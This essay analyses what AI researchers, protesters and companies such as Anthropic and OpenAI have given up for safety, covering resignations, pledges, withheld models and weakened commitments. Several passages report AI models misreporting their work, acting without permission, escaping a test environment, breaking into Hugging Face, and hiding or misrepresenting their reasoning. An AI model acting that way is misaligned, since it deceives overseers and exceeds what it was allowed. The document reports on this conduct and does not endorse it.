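Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and left two years later. According to TIME, he put about $2 million of equity at risk by not signing a non-disparagement agreement. He wrote on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, that the equity was worth about 85% of his family's net worth and that he had expected to lose it. He wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, although he wasn't sure yet what he would say and was a bit scared of media attention. He also didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth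 it.

He seems to have kept the equity. In May 2024, OpenAI promised not to cancel former employees' vested units, and the promise covered people who, like him, hadn't signed. He therefore risked the $2 million, but people who say he gave it up are probably wrong.

Kokotajlo's refusal is still strong evidence, because he couldn't count on OpenAI backing down. Some participants in the discussion doubted that a court would let a company take back vested equity. But even if he had thought he had a 50% chance of keeping his equity, he was accepting an expected loss of $1 million, or about 42% of what his family owned.

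He also benefited from refusing to sign. One participant argued that signing a non-disparagement agreement with a leading AI company should probably rule someone out of leadership positions in AI safety, especially in policy. If many people in the field agree, his refusal kept those careers open to him. It also made him well known, but no journalist had written about the exit agreements when he left, so refusing would have been an unlikely way to seek fame.

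The refusal most directly shows that Kokotajlo valued his freedom to criticise OpenAI more than most of his family's money. It isn't evidence of whether his later criticisms were right, since he hadn't yet decided what they were.

simeon_c suggested that funders could pay Kokotajlo part of what he had lost, to reward him and encourage others. If departing staff expected to get their money back, a refusal would cost them less and so reveal less about them. That might be a good trade anyway, because the public probably gains more from hearing what former employees know than from finding out which of them are most sincere. Another participant preferred to fund a legal challenge to the exit terms. A win in court would protect every former employee, including those who would never hear of a compensation fund.

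### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, spent three years in total at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that when Coxon resigned in September 2026, he said he was leaving the industry altogether and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

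He had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios that employees have to stay for six months before any stock vests, so he left with none. The size of his grant isn't public. If it vested evenly over four years, another two months would have earned him an eighth of it. On a $4 million grant, for example, he would have earned $500,000 by waiting until November, but still lost the other $3.5 million. The average of $44 million per employee is no guide to what he gave up, because someone hired in the spring of 2026 missed most of the rise in Anthropic's value.

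Coxon may lose more money by leaving the industry than he lost on the shares, since few other employers pay as well. But he loses that income gradually, and he can stop losing it whenever an AI company is willing to hire him.

Coxon presented the lost shares as evidence that his warning was honest. People often dismiss talk of extinction as marketing that makes AI companies sound powerful, and he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is a fair reply about Anthropic, but he still owns equity in OpenAI, which would also gain value if frightening claims about AI raise the value of AI companies in general. His later support for a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI is a better answer to the marketing theory.

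Axios calls Coxon a whistleblower in its headline, although he didn't report any specific wrongdoing. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners in overseeing its models. His resignation is evidence that someone who worked on Anthropic's models thought the whole race was too dangerous to take part in, not that the company has broken its safety rules.

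Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He wrote that people at the company really do believe AI could kill all humans, and put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making an AI far more capable than people reliably do what they want) and wasn't clearly on track to find one.

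Two researchers who both considered the danger serious made opposite choices, so belief in the danger can't be the whole reason Coxon left. Hubinger's case also shows that researchers who stay may still be worried. According to Stanciuc, Coxon thinks that researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Whether that is a good reason to stay depends on how much one company's restraint would achieve, which a resignation doesn't show.

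Hubinger may also have given something up with his reply. Giving a figure of 10% was fairly safe, since Anthropic's chief executive has given a similar one. Saying that the company had no plan, ten weeks before it sold shares to the public, was probably more awkward.

### Leaving with shares, or for a rival

Axios contrasts Coxon with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and "presumably after their stock vested". Outsiders usually have to guess, because companies don't publish what ordinary employees own. It is hard to say, for example, what Mrinank Sharma or Shaya Zarkesh gave up when they left Anthropic in 2026.

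Someone who leaves after their shares vest gives up less by leaving, but then has a reason not to criticise the company, because doing so could lower the value of those shares. The loss is rarely large. If a former employee holds $5 million of shares and their criticism lowers the price by 0.1%, they lose $5,000. The social consequences of attacking former colleagues are probably worse.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 after ten years there. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. By the standards of the checklist, his financial sacrifice was modest, since he was 75 and had sold his start-up to Google for $44 million. But he also told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. Scientists rarely say that about the research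 that made them famous, and his saying it is more persuasive than the salary he gave up.

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on keeping very advanced AI under control, until he left the company in May 2024. He said publicly that safety had become less of a priority there than new products. He joined Anthropic the same month and was leading its alignment science by late 2025, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025).

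Leike's holdings in either company aren't public, but the move may well have made him richer. OpenAI's valuation rose about tenfold between the share sale planned in late 2023 and March 2026. Options on $1 million of Anthropic stock from 2024 came to be worth about $66 million over roughly the same period. Leike couldn't have known about these gains when he moved, so they are no reason to doubt what he said about OpenAI. But changing employers is a much weaker signal than leaving the industry, since a researcher might do it for better pay, better colleagues or more computing power. It also expresses a different belief, since Leike objected to how OpenAI was building advanced AI, while Coxon objected to both companies.

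Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety. Investors valued their new company at $461 million in 2021 and at about $1.5 trillion when it went public. Leaving a successful employer for a start-up was risky at the time, but it would be odd to call it a sacrifice now.

### Protesters with no shares to lose

Some people who had no equity to give up have taken risks for AI safety. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, demanding that the company stop developing more powerful AI. He went without food for about a month. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet also went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. Trazzi stopped after about a week because of his health, and Sheremet stopped after a little over two weeks. They asked Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, to say that the company would stop building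 more advanced models if the other leading companies did the same.

Nobody can reimburse a hunger striker for damage to their health. The strikers gained some press coverage and the admiration of people who already agreed with them, which seems like little reward for anyone who didn't believe in the cause. Reichstadter also took legal risks. Police had arrested him earlier that year after protesters blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. An arrest is one of the easier sacrifices to confirm because it leaves a public record.

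The hunger strikers were almost certainly sincere, but they had much the same public evidence about AI as everyone else, so their sincerity adds little to that evidence. Coxon gave up less, at least physically, but he had worked on models at two of the leading companies. If he and a striker are equally sincere, his alarm is better evidence about the models.

Sacrifices that campaigners choose show more about their commitment than hardships other people impose on them. Nathan Calvin showed commitment by continuing to campaign after OpenAI subpoenaed him, not by receiving the subpoena, which he didn't choose.

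### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away far more money than anyone else in this section. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of them would donate 80% of their wealth (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). At the listing price, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, so each would give away roughly $16 billion and keep about $4 billion.

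Sloan's *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO* reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders' commitments as voluntary, revocable and not legally binding. It also reports that each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the listing. Regulatory filings confirm this for Dario and Daniela Amodei, who each sold 3,378,378 shares at $83, according to ANI's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO*. Seven sales of that size add up to 23.65 million shares, the total sold by existing shareholders in the listing, so the founders seem to have been the only insiders who sold shares that day. Both Amodeis had also sold shares in tender offers in June 2025 and April 2026.

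None of this breaks the pledge, since the $280 million is only about 7% of what each founder would keep after giving away 80%. But Fore describes the pledge as 80% of the founders' wealth, while Sloan describes it as 80% of their equity in the company. If it covers all their wealth, each founder owes charity about $224 million from the sale. If it covers only the shares they hold when they start giving, they might owe nothing on those already sold. Critics would need to know which they promised before accusing a founder of falling short.

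Ivan Vendrov's recruiter was already citing the founders' promise in 2022, so they made some version of it when they were much less rich. According to Sloan, they became billionaires less than two years before the listing. Promising most of a fortune that may never exist is easier than handing over $16 billion, so the early promise is weaker evidence of generosity than keeping it would be.

Other rich people's pledges give some reason to doubt that AI donors will follow through. According to Fore, critics complain that most signers of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth, haven't done so. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He still expects AI donors to act with more urgency, because they see both extreme danger and extreme promise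 in the technology.

Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, have signed a pledge to donate at least 10% of their income to effective charities, according to Transformer. That is much less than 80%, but it applies as soon as someone earns a salary. Evidence that they had kept the pledge for years would be more informative than any new announcement.

Outsiders will be able to check some of the founders' gifts, because American law requires directors and senior officers of listed companies to report gifts of their company's shares within two business days. Sales followed by cash donations would be harder to trace. The founders' lock-up lasts up to a year, so it would be unfair to expect much giving yet.

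It will also matter who receives the money. KSL reports that, according to the US Treasury secretary, at least one founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. The donation would benefit children, but it could also earn goodwill from an administration that regulates AI. The same would be true of a gift from OpenAI's leaders or from a critic of AI who wanted a government job.

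### Generosity and willingness to stop

If the founders complete their gifts, that will show that they are generous, but not that they would withhold a profitable model. Amodei didn't claim that it would. His stated reason for the pledge was the danger of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and he argued that wealthy people have an obligation to help prevent it.

The Giving Pledge offers a rough check on whether leaders who promise to give away their fortunes tend to be more cautious about AI. According to Fore, its signers include Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Larry Ellison. All three run or helped to build companies that have invested heavily in AI, and they have taken very different public positions on its dangers. If cautious and incautious leaders both make the promise, it is almost no evidence of caution, even if it is good evidence of generosity.

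A completed gift would reduce a founder's personal financial stake in a decision. Suppose withholding a model would cut Anthropic's share price by 10%. A founder with $20 billion of shares would lose $2 billion, but one who had given away 80% of those shares would lose $400 million. A revocable pledge doesn't have this effect, because the founder still owns all the shares and can decide to keep them. Even after a completed gift, a founder might still worry about the value of the charity's shares.

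The pledge also doesn't require the founders to give up power. Together they control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. Sloan reports that they keep this control as long as they collectively hold at least 2% of the ordinary shares they owned at the listing. They could therefore give away 80% of their stock without losing any of this control. By contrast, they could lose influence as well as money by withholding a product, because customers and staff might move to a competitor.

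Voting control could make it easier for Anthropic's founders to be cautious, since outside investors can't outvote them. It also means the founders can't easily blame shareholders if the company releases a model they consider unsafe.

### Employees' pledges

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation match, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimate that they have pledged shares worth about $23 billion and that Anthropic will add about $53 billion. That is about $2.30 for every dollar from an employee. Since Anthropic matches some pledges three to one and others one to one, roughly two-thirds of the pledged money must come from people on the older three-to-one terms.

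Anthropic's shareholders would pay for about 70% of the combined $76 billion, because the company provides the extra shares. An employee on the older terms who says they directed $4 million to charity may have given up only $1 million, before any tax deduction.

Accounts differ on whether employees can back out of their pledges. Drake Thomas, who pledged half of a grant, describes the pledge as legally binding, but UA.News says the eventual total depends on whether employees fulfil their commitments. Both can be right, because a binding pledge is a contract to give, not a completed gift. The gift is final once the shares reach a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor can recommend grants but can't take the money back. Many employees can't give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody yet knows how strictly Anthropic would enforce these contracts against its own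 staff.

Thomas has since wondered whether pledging so much was a mistake, because political donations might do more good and the pledged shares have to go to charities. The founders' promises aren't binding, so a founder who comes to think that political spending or a new company would do more good can redirect the money. Thomas's binding pledge is therefore in one respect better evidence than the founders' promises, even though the founders promised a larger percentage and thousands of times as much money.

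Employees who pledge also gain some power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi describes a class of shares that have no financial value but give employees votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to how much they have pledged. With the employees' support, the founders can overrule the trust that chooses most of the board. An employee might want those votes to protect the company's mission, but someone who just wants influence would value them too.

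Anthropic said that roughly 20% of its shares would go to the public good, counting the company's new fund and the various pledges. The table shows approximately where that figure comes from, assuming 18 billion shares, the number implied by a $1.5 trillion valuation at $83 each:

| Source | Share of Anthropic | Who bears the cost | Can they withdraw it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public benefit fund | 5% | All shareholders | Depends on the company |
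| Founders' pledges | 7.5% | The founders | Yes |
| Employees' pledges | 1.3% | The employees | Not freely, if Thomas's terms are typical |
| Company match | 3% | All shareholders | Depends on employees completing their gifts |

These come to about 17%, so Anthropic may have rounded up or counted some shares differently. The founders' revocable pledges are the largest part. If none of the founders gave anything, the total would fall to a little over 9%.

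### Sacrifices that stay private

All of these cases are public, and the people in them aren't typical. Coxon's resignation post went viral. A researcher who turned down a job at Anthropic that week over the same worries would have given up a similar grant, but would probably have told only a few friends.

Some people make a sacrifice public only as a disclosure, as Beth Barnes of METR did after selling her OpenAI equity. The sacrifice is easy to miss because she was paid for the shares, but she gave up whatever they have gained since. Thomas saw some value in having an employee at Anthropic who was visibly free of the bias that comes with owning shares. An employee who quietly declined equity would protect their own judgement but give outsiders no more reason to trust it.

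People may also keep their shares because they have no practical way to give them away. OpenAI let staff donate equity in 2021 and 2022, but the next opportunity didn't come until November 2025, about 18 months late, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). OpenAI then gave them only a short time to decide. An outsider who counted donations in 2024 would have mistaken some people who wanted to donate for people who wanted to keep the money.

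The sacrifices of people who stay and object are probably the hardest to see. They may lose promotions or friends, or spend years on arguments that their confidentiality agreements forbid them to describe. Suppose 20 employees object to a planned release. If managers agree to delay it, nobody has a reason to resign and the public hears nothing. If managers refuse, two of the 20 might leave and explain why. Public resignations therefore reveal mostly the arguments that safety staff lost, which makes companies look worse than they are. Confidentiality agreements and the fear of losing unvested shares have the opposite effect, because they hide some of those losses.

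Anthropic and OpenAI know how many employees have declined equity, and they could ask people who leave whether safety was a reason. If they published both totals each year, without names, outsiders could tell whether Kokotajlo and Coxon were rare exceptions or just the ones who became famous.

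## What have AI companies given up for safety?

Companies can give up far more than any employee can, but their motives are harder to work out. Several people usually have to agree before a company withholds a model. The safety team may think the model is dangerous, the lawyers may fear a lawsuit, and the sales staff may think it isn't good enough to sell. Outsiders see only the decision, but they can still ask, as with individuals, how likely it would have been if the company cared only about profit.

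A company gives up very little on the day it makes a safety commitment, meaning a public promise to do or not do something for the sake of safety. Better evidence of its willingness to sacrifice for safety comes later, if keeping the promise becomes expensive.

### Models that companies held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It used the model for safety research and didn't offer it to the public until March 2023. Anthropic said at the time that it tries not to speed up progress in AI, and that it was releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

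Anthropic may have lost the lead in consumer chatbots because of the delay, but it couldn't have known that in 2022. Even OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT as a research preview, didn't expect it to become so popular. Anthropic had only about forty staff late that year, and a small company with an unfinished product might have waited for commercial reasons anyway. It probably thought it was giving up much less than it turned out to be.

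Google also had a chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT came out. In December 2022, Google executives told staff that a chatbot's mistakes would hurt the company's reputation more than a start-up's. Google was cautious while that seemed good for business, but three months later, with ChatGPT threatening its search engine, it released a chatbot based on LaMDA.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it wouldn't offer the model to the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave access to organisations that could use it to repair their systems. According to The Blaze, these included Cisco, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else and promised the participants up to $100 million of free usage.

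The restriction also had commercial advantages. Many of the participants were large companies that Anthropic would want as customers anyway. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic also told investors a shortage of computing power will probably limit demand for advanced AI. Chips that aren't running Mythos can run other Claude models, so withholding Mythos cost Anthropic less than the sales it would have made from the model.

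Calling a model too dangerous to release is also good advertising. OpenAI made a similar claim in 2019 about GPT-2, which now looks weak, and released the full model nine months later. Anthropic's claim about Mythos is easier to check, because the makers of the software can confirm whether the flaws are real. Even if the danger is real, Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI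 holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

OpenAI made the announcement at an awkward time, a day before the annual developer conference where it has often launched products. But it had released a different model the week before, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by early December, so it lost at most about two months of the extra sales a better model would have brought.

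Even a company that cared only about profit might have accepted that loss, because businesses don't want an agent that misreports its work, and OpenAI was already dealing with the consequences of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models. But Jain named specific failures and described a real trade-off, since Astra was also less "lazy" than earlier models when a task became difficult. Another company might have released Astra with a warning.

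OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models that month, after an agent escaped a secure testing environment and reached the internet. The Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI decided not to resume training the model responsible. The cost of that decision depends on how far the training had got. Altman also said OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026, citing safety. Investors and staff will have to wait longer to sell their shares. But an index of chip makers' shares had fallen 29% between 22 June and 29 July, so it may not have been a good time to list anyway.

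### Customers that companies turned away

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by Chinese firms, even if they operate outside China. It said such companies might have to share data with China's government, and could use Claude to help China's military or to train competing models. Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. A loss of $300 million a year would be about 6.5% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion.

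The rule was also likely to please officials in Washington, and it protected Anthropic's business, because a Chinese developer that trains its own model on Claude's answers can sell a cheaper competitor. These advantages don't show that the security concern was insincere, but they make the refusal weaker evidence than the lost revenue suggests.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which began five months later, is harder to explain as good business. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. The company argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own.

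The contract itself was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. It was worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Anthropic took in that much in about 16 days of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $16.8 billion according to thezvi, it took in that much in little more than a day.

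But the government punished Anthropic well beyond cancelling a contract. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a label the government had reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut commercial ties with the company. Anthropic warned that this could cost it billions, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. Officials had threatened the designation before Anthropic gave its final answer, so the company knew roughly what it was risking.

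Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case, which concerned a different rule. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work, but the ruling doesn't stop other agencies from using it. Anthropic said it was considering further review, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

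Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store within days, and giving in might have driven away staff who joined because of the company's principles. But profit alone would explain the refusal only if Anthropic expected these benefits to outweigh a possible loss of billions and a fight with its own government, which seems unlikely.

Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which gave the Pentagon another supplier. OpenAI said the agreement contained similar limits. If it did, Anthropic may have given up a lot over a difference in wording; otherwise, OpenAI gained a customer by accepting weaker limits.

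The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic is willing to lose a customer to keep limits on how people use Claude. It's weaker evidence that Anthropic would stop building more capable versions of Claude, a step that would cost it far more.

In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new AI principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it didn't have. Google might well have lost the competition, so it may have given up very little.

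### Promises that companies weakened

Those AI principles included a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google dropped the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and a colleague wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google may have changed its mind about the ethics of military work, but by then military AI contracts had become much more attractive, so keeping the promise would have meant giving up more money.

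Anthropic's most important safety promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, consisted largely of "if-then" commitments. If a model became capable enough to be dangerous in some specified way, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. They and many others took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it had to.

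In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, separating what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter safeguards for future models are now in the second group, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals for itself, which it calls "not hard commitments".

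Anthropic had kept the old promise when it considered the costs reasonable (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025 it introduced the third of its safety levels, ASL-3, which included filters to stop Claude from helping people make chemical or biological weapons. But that month it also narrowed the promise slightly, by amending the level's security standard to no longer require protection against technically sophisticated employees stealing a model. It said that theft by a few insiders was a much smaller danger than large numbers of users getting around the filters.

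Anthropic gave up the promise when it might soon have reached the next levels, where keeping the promise would have been far more expensive. Those levels were widely understood to require protection against hackers working for governments, and Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of such security "currently not possible". Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. He saw no plausible way to meet the requirements that quickly without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting Claude so heavily that the effect would be similar.

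Anthropic says it made the change because its tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, governments have been slow to act, and one company can't meet the highest requirements alone. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition".

Williams and Freund add a reason that fits the evidence on motivated reasoning. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. An evaluator would have been under great pressure to say "probably fine" if the alternative was stopping the company for a year. Removing that consequence makes it easier to answer honestly, but the answer may then have no effect on what the company does.

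The old promise was also weaker than it sounded. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for people thinking its commitment was stricter than it was. Williams and Freund had already thought the company was unlikely to pause. This makes the retreat of February 2026 less dramatic, but it also means Anthropic deserved less credit for the promise.

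Critics saw a breach of trust. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and would rely on arguments it found reasonable. Williams and Freund were also negative at first but became more positive. They thought it better to admit that a promise was unrealistic than to leave it in the policy, and they liked a new requirement to publish regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally. But they pointed out that Anthropic had not promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, though it could have done so at a much lower cost than a pause.

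In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate. Every AI company has that freedom, so the clarification gives outsiders no new commitment to hold Anthropic to.

OpenAI abandoned a promise to cap its investors' returns. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it limited its first investors to 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Anything above that would go to its non-profit parent. The cap was meant for a future in which OpenAI's technology produced enormous wealth, and it would cost investors nothing unless the company became extraordinarily successful.

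OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would replace the caps with ordinary shares, and completed the change that October. Altman said the capped structure had made sense when one company might dominate advanced AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. OpenAI also needed money, and SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could have halved a planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI hadn't restructured.

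The non-profit received about 26% of the company in exchange. Whether that was a good deal for the public depends on how much OpenAI is eventually worth. Suppose the caps had limited everyone else to a total of $1 trillion. The non-profit would have received nothing from the first $1 trillion OpenAI produced and everything after that. With 26% of the shares, it does better if the total is below about $1.35 trillion and worse if it is above. At $10 trillion, it would get $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion. The $1 trillion figure is invented, and the calculation leaves out extra shares the non-profit could receive if the price rises enough. But the non-profit still gives up the most if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable, which is the case the caps were meant for.

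### Would it help if one company paused?

Anthropic defends its new policy mainly by arguing that a pause by one company could make everyone less safe. If a careful company stops while others continue, Anthropic says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

Suppose two companies are trying to build the first AI that can do most AI research by itself, and one is more careful than the other. If the careful company paused, it could halve the risk of its own model causing a catastrophe, but it would be less likely to finish first.

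| | Careful company finishes first | Rival finishes first | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither pauses | 50% chance, 10% risk | 50% chance, 20% risk | 15% |
| Only the careful company pauses | 20% chance, 5% risk | 80% chance, 20% risk | 17% |
| Both pause | 50% chance, 5% risk | 50% chance, 10% risk | 7.5% |

With these invented numbers, a lone pause makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, but the result is easy to reverse. If the rival's model had a 12% risk instead of 20%, a lone pause would reduce the overall risk from 11% to 10.6%. With the original numbers, pausing is the better choice if the chance that the rival would follow is above about 21%.

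The argument therefore depends heavily on how much more careful a company is than its rivals, which its own staff are badly placed to judge. Shaya Zarkesh thought that people at Anthropic were too quick to see OpenAI's actions as competitive moves. If both companies believe they are the more careful one, neither will pause alone, even though each would prefer a joint pause.

People also disagree about whether other companies would follow if one paused. Karnofsky thinks a lone pause now would mostly look like crying wolf, because the tests can't show clearly that the models are dangerous. He doesn't rule out that it could be the best option in future. Williams and Freund think a pause would be a credible signal of danger and could push others to act. It would be a costly signal, but like a researcher's resignation, it would mainly show that the company was worried. Other companies might still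 think the company was wrong.

The Pentagon dispute partly supports the argument, since a competitor quickly took Anthropic's place. But a company can lose a customer to a competitor much more easily than it can lose a technical lead. Whether it loses the lead depends on how far behind the competitor is, so a company six months ahead could pause for three months and still be first.

A company that sincerely believes the argument would usually act the same as one that just finds it convenient, but they should act differently in a few situations. A sincere company should want laws that bind everyone, including itself. Anthropic has argued for legally enforceable ways for competitors to coordinate, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. But Williams and Freund thought in March that Anthropic's efforts to get stronger regulation fell short of what its own reasoning required. Conrad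 Stosz, who used to lead the US government centre that tests AI models, complained that the companies were drawing up their own auditing standards and weren't asking for more oversight from the centre.

A company that uses competition as an excuse for not slowing down should also promise to slow down if that excuse disappears. Anthropic says it will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, or if all its competitors near that level can make strong arguments that their models are safe. But Anthropic decides whether either condition holds, and a company that wanted to continue could nearly always find a competitor that was close behind or not careful enough. These promises would be much stronger if someone else decided whether the conditions were met.

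An AI company should also sometimes act on its safety arguments when they're inconvenient. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. OpenAI has never done this. It could reasonably say that no rival has met the conditions, but outsiders should be suspicious of an AI company that always concludes it should keep going.

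### Calling for a slowdown and releasing new models

In the autumn of 2026, the companies began asking for the joint slowdown that this argument supports. In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced AI and promised that Anthropic would slow its own. Altman and Musk backed the call. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

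Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay and Claude Sonnet 5.5 six days after that. These releases don't quite contradict the essay, because a company can sell models it has already trained while it slows work on stronger ones. But Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. A real slowdown would eventually leave it with fewer new models to sell.

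Anthropic's plans also conflict with a slowdown more seriously. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for other companies to do the same, but it will do the rest of what Amodei proposed only if the whole industry does.

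Anthropic has also made a slowdown more expensive for itself. It has promised to pay at least $518 billion for computing over the next decade. It must pay about 80% of that, or about $41 billion a year if spread evenly, even if it doesn't use the capacity. On thezvi's higher estimate of roughly $800 billion in commitments, the compulsory yearly payment would be about $64 billion. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to cover two or three years of these payments with no revenue, and it could keep selling its existing models. So it could survive a pause of several months, though its shareholders might lose a great deal.

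Investors briefly took the idea of a slowdown seriously. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $600 billion in value on 14 and 15 September. The shares recovered partly because Amodei and Altman stressed that they wouldn't invest less. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, thought the calls for caution were meant to win over investors before the AI companies went public, and could help the largest companies keep out smaller ones. The fall in share prices counts against the first part of that theory, but large companies could well find strict safety rules easier to afford.

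In November the companies faced a harder version of the same choice. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest models could be safely released. These models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some hid or misrepresented their reasoning. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

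OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". It also said it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training so it could improve security.

Mills's sources were anonymous, and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Worried employees are probably more likely to talk to reporters. But neither company disputed in its reply that its staff had these doubts, and Anthropic admitted that the hardest safety work was still ahead.

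Some staff have suggested keeping the strongest models for internal use. This would be a smaller sacrifice than it seems, because the companies would lose sales but could still use the models for research, including research on building the next model. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Keeping models internal may also do less to protect the public than expected, since unreleased models were behind some of the worst incidents so far, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic said similarly in its reply that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

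Stopping training would be a much bigger sacrifice, since the company would give up future models as well as present sales. Both companies have paused some training while they investigated incidents, but Fortune reported that they were also said to be working on more powerful models at the time. Outsiders would need to know how long each pause lasted and whether the chips sat idle or moved to another project to judge what the companies gave up, because a pause that only reordered the work would have been a very small sacrifice.

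### Safety's share of computing power

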